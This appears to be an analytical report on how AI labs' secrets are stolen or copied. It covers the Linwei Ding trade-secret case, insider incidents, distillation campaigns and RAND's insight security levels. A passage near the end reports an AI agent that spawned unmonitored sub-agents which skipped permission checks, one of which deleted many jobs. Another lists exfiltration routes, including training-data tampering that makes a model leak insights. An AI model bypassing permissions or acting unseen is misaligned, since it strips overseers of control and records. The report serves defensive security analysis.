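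Google discovered the earlier uploads only when it searched Ding's network history, after learning on about 29 December that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

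### The charges and the two offences

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed on 5 March, contains four counts, all for theft of trade secrets. They cover two versions of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its GPU systems, and its cluster management software. Some reports say that Ding faced 14 counts in 2024, but prosecutors added the espionage charges only in the superseding indictment of 4 February 2025, which replaced the first one. They now sorted the material into seven categories:

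1. specifications for the main components of the TPU
2. the design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems
3. software for running TPUs together
4. the design and performance of GPU machines and systems
5. software for running GPUs together
6. a chip component for Google's SmartNIC, a card that moves data quickly between machines
7. networking software for the SmartNIC.

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each category of trade secret. Both offences cover knowingly taking, copying or possessing a trade secret without permission. They differ mainly in what the thief must intend or know.

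| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Harm to the owner | The thief intends or knows that the theft will cause it | No requirement |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No requirement |
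| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Jury's verdict, January 2026 | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
| Judge's ruling, August 2026 | Convictions stand | Acquitted on all seven |

The charges in Ding's case differed in whether they required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign state. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explained that the law defines a foreign "instrumentality" broadly, so the beneficiary does not have to be a ministry or a spy agency.

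Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law "requires no such government interaction" despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. A thief acting alone can therefore commit the offence if he has the necessary intent or knowledge.

But Chhabria also said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

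### The defence and the verdict

When the trial opened in January 2026, Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that Google and the prosecutors were trying to turn the company's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury. "That is not a crime" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026).

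A company can mark almost anything confidential and dismiss an employee for copying it, but a trade secret conviction depends partly on the owner's efforts to protect the information. This is why both indictments describe Google's guards, cameras, login rules and staff training at length. The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, so they could not convict Ding simply for breaking his employment agreement.

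The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, so it must have rejected the defence's argument for at least some documents in every category.

To link the theft to China's government, prosecutors relied mostly on Ding's plans for Zhisuan. He had cited national AI policies in presentations to investors. He had also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China develop computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* also states that he intended to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips.

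An FBI official went further in the same announcement and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the thefts the same way. But evidence that Ding hoped to work with state bodies does not show that any of them asked him to steal.

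### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. They argued, among other things, that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Chhabria rejected that claim on 12 June, finding the prosecutors' other reasons for removing them credible, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). On 29 June he refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left the espionage counts for a later decision.

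The problem with those counts was timing. Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts between 1 June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but the earliest specific evidence in the superseding indictment that he wanted to benefit the Chinese state was a presentation from 17 November 2023, seven months after that period ended. At the hearings, Chhabria also discussed what Ding had done in September and October, but that was still months after the charged thefts. He called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from his later dealings with state bodies.

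Prosecutor Casey Boome answered that jurors could reasonably conclude that Ding had planned his later actions from the beginning. He argued that the plan to make Zhisuan succeed through partnerships with the Chinese state could date back as far as May 2022.

The prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then there was plenty of evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies. But economic espionage requires a theft of trade secrets, and Chhabria couldn't see how moving already stolen documents "to a different medium" was another theft. In May a prosecutor called the uploads and downloads two separate instances of the same crime, but in June a colleague described them as different means of committing one continuing crime.

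Even if the download could count as theft, Chhabria did not think prosecutors had presented it to the jury that way. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding intended or knew he would benefit China's government. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he gave three reasons:

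- Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government.
- Nothing indicated that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government.
- The evidence suggested only that, between September and December 2023, he had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Ding's incompetence apparently helped him too. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) wrote in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing and "even a defendant's ineptitude" can undermine proof that a thief meant to help a foreign government. Someone who copies files without much of a plan is less likely to have already decided who his customers will be.

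The distinction between benefiting a government and making money from it is not very convincing by itself, since a government that buys a working supercomputer presumably benefits. The argument about timing is much stronger. The Chinese state is an obvious buyer of computing power, so Ding may well have thought of it as a customer in 2022, but prosecutors needed evidence that he had. The acquittal means only that they failed to prove his intent at the time of the theft.

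### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

Ding was appealing his conviction by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal a judge's acquittal after a jury's verdict, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted, but it is unclear whether they have.

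The State Department then acted against Ding's business partners. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the company that runs MiraclePlus, and on three investment partnerships connected to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The government had first used the act only that February, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

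The act covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, and people associated with them. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to complete certain transactions to wind down existing business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

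A State Department spokesman called trade secret theft a serious threat to "national security interests" (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). China's government strongly objected to the US sanctions on five Chinese firms (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

The sanctions don't revive the espionage case, because the State Department could punish MiraclePlus for its connection to the theft without proving to a jury that Ding had meant to help Beijing. MiraclePlus's investment in Zhisuan does not show that it knew about the stolen files or was acting for the Chinese state.

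### What the case shows about secrecy

Ding's case is often useful to people who want labs to keep their research from China, but it doesn't closely match the danger they describe. All seven categories of trade secrets in the charges concern chips, networking, or software for running data centres. Some of that software knowledge might count as algorithmic insight, but prosecutors did not charge Ding with taking model weights or a method for training better models.

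Google would have had commercial reasons to keep some of this material secret even if no foreign government had wanted it. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Google had already withheld the documents from publication, but Ding's job gave him access to them. A stricter publication policy would not have changed that. Withholding the documents did preserve their legal protection, which helped prosecutors afterwards.

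Google's internal security failed to stop Ding from taking the files. The company had guards, cameras, two-factor logins, records of file transfers, and automatic limits on network access from China. It also restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose work related to them. Ding was one of those employees, and he could read detailed designs for TPUs although he worked mainly on GPU software. If he didn't need those designs to do his job, narrower access might have reduced what he could take.

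The badge system failed because a colleague scanned Ding's card for him. The monitoring system detected the December 2023 uploads within days, but Google did not find the earlier ones until 19 months after they had begun. By then Ding had advertised his experience at Google on a stage in Beijing. A professional spy would probably have been more discreet, so the thefts that companies discover may not be typical of all thefts. One conviction is also weak evidence of how common such thefts are.

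The case offers some support for keeping secrets even when security is poor. If Google had published its TPU designs in 2022, every Chinese chip company could have studied them. Instead, one employee took copies, and the FBI later seized his devices and searched his accounts. Prosecutors did not allege in either indictment that a Chinese company built anything from the files. Someone in China may still have seen them, because Ding had well over a year to share them. But a theft like this may do much less harm than publication, particularly when the thief is disorganised and still looking for investors.

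The acquittal does not rule out that such thefts help the Chinese state. The court had to decide what Ding intended or knew when he copied the files, while someone setting security policy needs to know who might eventually benefit. Zhisuan planned to sell its services to government agencies and universities, so a private theft could have helped the state even if no official had known about it.

The reverse mistake is to treat every theft by someone with Chinese business ties as a state operation. American investigators had Ding's devices, his accounts and his company's documents, but they couldn't prove that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. A lab that discovers a theft will usually have less evidence, and it may never learn whether the thief was working for a government, a competitor or himself.

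## Other thefts, breaches and copying at AI labs

Apart from Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, the public record of stolen secrets at American AI labs is short. An intruder read internal discussions at OpenAI in 2023, a security startup got into some of Anthropic's business systems, and two engineers, one of them at OpenAI, face accusations of taking or recording confidential material. Nobody has shown that a government obtained an algorithmic insight in any of these cases. Three American agencies say that Chinese companies have also copied American models on a huge scale, but by using the models rather than breaking into the labs.

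### Intrusions from outside

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

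This is the known case closest to what advocates of secrecy fear, because the forum dealt with how the technology worked. But the only evidence about the hacker's identity is OpenAI's own belief, which the FBI had no chance to check. Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

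Publishing less would not have kept the hacker out of OpenAI's forum. The company was already becoming more secretive, and left training details out of the GPT-4 technical report that March. Letting each team see only its own discussions might have limited the damage.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking its rules for outside security testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal research standards.

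No state was involved, and Cathedral, a startup that sells security, has a reason to make its demonstration sound alarming. Still, a hostile government could presumably have done the same. The internal messages matter most, because the OpenAI breach showed that staff discussions can contain technical secrets even when the code is stored elsewhere.

Some hackers with suspected links to China have targeted AI policy experts instead of the labs. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official. The experts' accounts might contain information about US government plans, but probably not about how to train a model. The security company Proofpoint called the group "China-aligned", a weaker claim than saying the Chinese government ran it.

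### Employees and job applicants

In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and had sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company said Li had admitted taking files. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material.

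The files may well have included algorithmic insights, but xAI's complaint was about a move to an American competitor, not to a foreign state. Li had worked on the technology, so withholding papers from outsiders could not have kept it from him.

The FBI arrested another engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October 2026, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI. Staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, had no permission to attend meetings in the room, where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed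 or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, but not with trade secret theft or economic espionage. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

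The evidence that the Saudi government was involved is suggestive but disputed. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors said Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors also said a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the flight that Alfozan's wife and son took out of the country the day after his arrest.

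His lawyers answered that the official was related to his wife by marriage, 凤凰网 reported. They said the family had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave there. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to have a citizenship interview.

On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report, quoted a defence motion claiming prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating and had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. They said many of these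 included discussions of "what may be trade secrets".

If he installed the device on 28 September, it can't have made most of those recordings, so he may have been recording colleagues for weeks. But files on his computer don't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia heard the recordings, and prosecutors had not said by October what he meant to do with them. His trial is due in January, according to Cedar News' *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

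A stricter publication policy would not have prevented any of this. It might even make eavesdropping more attractive, since a rival who can't read about a method in a paper has more reason to listen in on its inventors.

Anthropic's warning to investors about job applicants with false identities is harder to interpret. The company wrote that it expected such attempts to continue, as Constantin reported, but the warning didn't identify the applicants or their motives. False identities don't always indicate an attempt to steal research. American prosecutors have brought cases over North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs under false names, largely to earn money for their government.

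### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation is a separate channel because the copier needs only to use a product. In a simple version, the copier collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to reduce this sum over all the pairs of questions x and answers y:

−Σ log q(y | x)

Here q(y | x) is the probability that the weaker model gives answer y to question x. As the sum falls, the weaker model becomes more likely to answer as the stronger one did.

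Distillation does not depend on a lab's papers, so a lab that published no research would still face it if it had customers. A lab can defend itself by checking who uses its models, looking for suspicious accounts and hiding some of the output, as OpenAI did with o1's chains of thought. Withholding papers does not help, except that papers may teach a copier how to make better use of the model's answers.

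The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation was "not inherently nefarious". She said that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models, and that academics often use distillation in their research. American companies object when Chinese competitors covertly distil their models in breach of the terms of use.

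Those complaints grew more specific during 2026. In February, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as Yusuf Mahmood recounted in testimony to the committee. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026).

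In April the White House made a similar accusation against China. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that the advisory listed which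 models each company had targeted.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. A government can know what its companies are doing without directing them, so this is stronger evidence that the government tolerated the campaigns than that they were state espionage.

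China rejected the accusations. CNN quoted the embassy as calling the American complaints about distillation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress", while a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed that progress to self-reliance and called for more cooperation. Reuters reported in November that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. That is a different defence, because the officials were disputing whether distillation is wrong, not whether Chinese companies do it.

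US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China then warned of countermeasures if America tried to constrain Chinese models.

A piece in Just Security argued for sanctions on the grounds that the companies' technical defences had not been enough. Anthropic's experience supports that concern. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one distillation case involved Fable and Mythos, its most capable classes of model. None of the other misuse cases it described involved them.

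### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A small number of good examples can have a large effect late in training, so the amount of text taken from American models doesn't show how much it helped. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, of which even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1%. But in its R1 paper, DeepSeek described using about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to make much smaller models far better at reasoning. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, 20 times as many,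 although some were probably useless and they were split among three companies.

Distillation can't explain everything, because a company still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to train on the answers. American models' outputs also don't contain the engineering methods for cheaper training that Amodei praised in DeepSeek's work. A company that relies on copying will usually remain somewhat behind the model it copies. The public evidence therefore fits a description of distillation as one factor among several better than as the "critical core", though the agencies may have classified evidence that would change this.

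Neither account gives American labs much reason to stop publishing. If the American official is right, Chinese companies caught up mainly through a channel that publication rules don't affect. If the other factors matter more, as the people close to Chinese developers say, withholding research helps only if American papers are an important factor. Chinese companies do use published American methods, such as Muon, but they also make their own discoveries.

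### Jacob Coxon's 90% estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could destroy humanity. A month later he was 90% sure that Chinese spies worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Malayalam-language report by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). He also said that China was capable of hacking American AI companies and stealing their technology.

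Coxon's time at Anthropic gives his opinion some weight, but he was a researcher, not an investigator of spies, and he was there too briefly to have had much time to see anything suspicious. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reported that he left before his shares vested, so he doesn't profit if his statements raise the company's value.

Someone could arrive at 90% without any inside knowledge. Dean's forecast assumed that 0.5% of employees with access to important insights were leaking them. With the same formula, the chance of at least one spy reaches 90% in a group of about 460 people:

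1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.90

Even if the rate were ten times lower, a group of about 4,600 would be enough. Coxon's estimate is plausible because both labs are large companies. But if it rests only on their size, it is a guess about large organisations in general, like Amodei's remark that any company of 1,000 has a spy, and shouldn't count as new evidence.

The estimate is also about whether spies are present, not what they have obtained. A spy in the sales department might never see a training method, while one on the right research team could pass on several.

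### What the public record misses

The table compares the main cases apart from Ding's.

| Case | What someone took or may have taken | Evidence about a state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI breach, 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to one |
| xAI's suit against Li, 2025 | Files about Grok | xAI alleged a move to OpenAI |
| Cathedral's intrusion, 2026 | Business records; some internal messages, by Cathedral's account | An American lab's dispute with a security startup |
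| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | Recordings of meetings | Prosecutors allege Saudi contacts but have not charged espionage |
| False applicants at Anthropic, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Distillation, since late 2024 | Models' answers | US agencies think China's government was probably aware |

No unpublished algorithmic insight is known to have reached a government in any of these cases. The same is true of Ding's case, because prosecutors never showed that China's government received his files. The OpenAI breach, Li's files and Alfozan's recordings are the most likely to have included such insights, but there is no proof that a government obtained any of this material.

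Thefts may have happened even though no cases are known. Spies try to leave no trace, and a company that notices a theft may not learn who was responsible or may decide not to announce it. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it. Intelligence agencies may also hide what they know to protect their sources.

Some invented numbers show how much these gaps matter. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of noticing a state's theft, a 50% chance of identifying the state if it does, and a 50% chance of the case then becoming public. Each theft has only a 7.5% chance of entering the record. If n thefts occur independently, the chance that none becomes public is:

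(1 − 0.075)ⁿ

On these assumptions, the chance of an empty record is 46% if there were 10 successful thefts but only 2% if there were 50. An empty record is therefore quite compatible with a handful of thefts, but would be surprising if there had been dozens. If labs notice a smaller share of thefts than assumed, even dozens could remain secret.

Those who describe the threat also have reasons to make it sound serious. Labs want protection from Chinese competitors, security companies want customers, and agencies want money and authority. In the Justice Department's announcement of Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised President Trump for creating the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force that Clayton leads. The FBI's director promised to protect American superintelligence research, although Alfozan was charged with intercepting conversations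 and the complaint did not say who would have received them.

These incentives can lead officials to exaggerate a publicly known case while more serious thefts remain undiscovered. A lab deciding how well to guard its methods should therefore take the possibility of hidden theft seriously, but it shouldn't treat every arrest or warning as proof that a foreign government already has those methods.

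## How well a lab can guard an idea against a state

Known thefts are too few to show how often a state could steal a secret from an AI lab, so much of the evidence is expert judgement. In May 2025, RAND asked security specialists how spies might steal algorithmic insights and what would stop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results on 20 July 2026. They concluded that a lab can defend its methods against criminals and still operate much like a normal company, but that keeping out a leading state would mean restricting where researchers work, travel and perhaps even live. No frontier lab appears to have that level of security.

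### Twenty experts and their ratings

Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. For each way of stealing an insight, the participants answered yes or no to whether attackers with different resources could use it and whether a lab could counter it. The researchers converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' and defences' scores to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

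These scores measure whether experts think an attack is feasible, not how often it would succeed. An attack that every expert considers feasible presumably gets a high score even if it would fail nine times out of ten. The case for withholding an insight depends on the chance p that a state obtains it anyway, and p can't be derived from these scores.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people) and three in hardware security in the group. They listed only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. The group was well placed to judge how spies break into organisations, but probably knew less about how AI researchers share ideas and how much their work would suffer if they had to stop sharing them. RAND later sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an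 industry body for frontier labs, and this may have filled part of the gap.

### Five kinds of attacker

The framework comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level that should stop it. The 2026 study keeps the same attacker classes but adapts the security levels to protect algorithmic insights, calling them insight security levels (ISLs).

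| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some measures it adds for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on key computers |
| ISL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
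| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices for AI research; software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
| ISL4 | Leading state's standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Shielded and soundproof rooms; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; travel rules |
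| ISL5 | Top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff; no remote work; physically isolated facilities |

States have advantages beyond their budgets. Attackers in the top two classes can intercept communications and give their agents legal cover, and the very best have access built up over decades. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 operations a year at the $10 million level, so one of them could target every frontier lab annually and still have most of its capacity left. They expected only a handful of operations in the top class.

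A lab at any of RAND's first four security levels should "likely" stop most attacks of the matching class, while the fifth requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the lab would do so. Even a lab that did everything on RAND's list could lose an insight to a sufficiently determined state.

Each security level for insights includes the measures for protecting model weights at the same level and adds more. A lab can therefore be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, but not the other way round.

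### Forty-four ways out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which an insight could leave a lab, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence
- surveillance and other difficult routes into data or networks
- physical access
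- attacks through suppliers.

Thirty-eight of the routes for stealing an idea come from the earlier work on model weights. The six new ones are former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals insights. Most of these work because people can see, hear or explain an idea, but not a file of several terabytes.

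A long list of routes is a problem for a defender even if each one is well guarded. Suppose a state tries all 44, the attempts are independent, and the lab has a 99% chance of stopping each. The chance that it stops all of them is:

0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.64

If a lab faces 45 independent attempts to steal an idea and has a 95% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping them all is only about 10%. These invented figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because real operations often depend on several routes working together, and a lab can defeat such an operation by blocking one of them. But some routes are enough by themselves, so excellent protection against hackers can't make up for an employee who talks.

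The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the biggest concern. Its methods include bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job applicants, but the experts also worried about well-meaning staff who say too much at conferences or parties. The group included three specialists in human intelligence, which may partly explain the ranking. Still, the known cases also involve insiders. Ding and the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of recording meetings were both employees with legitimate access.

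Even the weakest attackers, with $1,000 and a few days, had several routes open to them, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deceiving staff and tampering with outside software. These routes work mainly because the lab makes a mistake, so a state doesn't need its best people to use them.

Anthropic accidentally disclosed internal information twice in March 2026, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the planned announcement. Later that month, the company exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. RAND counts software built around a model to improve its results as a possible algorithmic insight, so the second disclosure may have given away algorithmic insights without any spying.

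A lab can't rely on guarding only its few most valuable insights, because an insight's value has little to do with how easy it is to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues didn't try to match particular defences to particular types of insight, because a single training recipe is held in code, documents and people's memories, each vulnerable to different attacks.

The labs' own AI systems add another weakness. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might reveal a project to an employee who has no permission to see it. These systems are also hard to monitor. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's own document, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted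 a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring these agents and found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was an accident but has no record to confirm this. If an agent had copied a training method instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert the company.

### What levels 4 and 5 would demand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most labs could put the first two levels in place quickly and might already have done so. ISL3 would be more inconvenient, but defence contractors and other security-conscious companies already work under similar rules.

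At ISL4, researchers would do sensitive work in soundproof rooms shielded against radio signals and without wireless internet. They would leave outside devices at the door, go through screening on the way out, and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take compulsory holidays, when colleagues might notice irregularities the absent person had been hiding. The lab would review staff publications and plant false information to trace leaks. It would also ban AI coding assistants that don't run locally, which would be awkward for companies that build and depend on such assistants.

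At ISL5, the most sensitive insights would exist only in physically hardened facilities with no connection to outside networks. Staff would need government clearance or an equivalent, could not work on insights from home, and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is especially hard for AI researchers because they often combine ideas from several areas. The lab would buy equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, in case a state had tampered with one supplier's equipment. It would make no exceptions to these rules, even if an important system had stopped working.

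Even ISL4's strict controls wouldn't reliably identify a spy whom a state had placed on the staff. They mainly limit how much any one person can take. Clearance at ISL5 addresses the problem more directly, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it imperfect too. Both levels also take a long time to reach. A lab can't put up shielded buildings or vet hundreds of people in the weeks after it discovers something valuable, and it may need government help for some of the work.

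The measures Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 against an all-out Chinese effort are close to ISL5, so they look fairly realistic beside this list. He hoped that hedge-fund methods could stop ordinary economic espionage, and he may be right about the industrial spies in RAND's third class. But those methods would probably not stop a leading state's standard operations, which belong to the fourth class.

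The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, about dividing up knowledge, and about the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical security. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts probably know more about what intelligence services do, but they come from organisations that treat such restrictions as normal, so they may underestimate how much the restrictions would bother researchers who can easily find another job.

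The other dispute was about lost productivity. Both sides generally accepted that states were a threat and that strong security would slow research. They disagreed about whether protecting particular insights was worth the disruption, which security expertise can't settle.

### Why weights are easier to isolate

On RAND's 2024 scale, even a lab at the second level keeps its weights only on servers, which rules out any attack that depends on finding them on someone's laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate insights completely.

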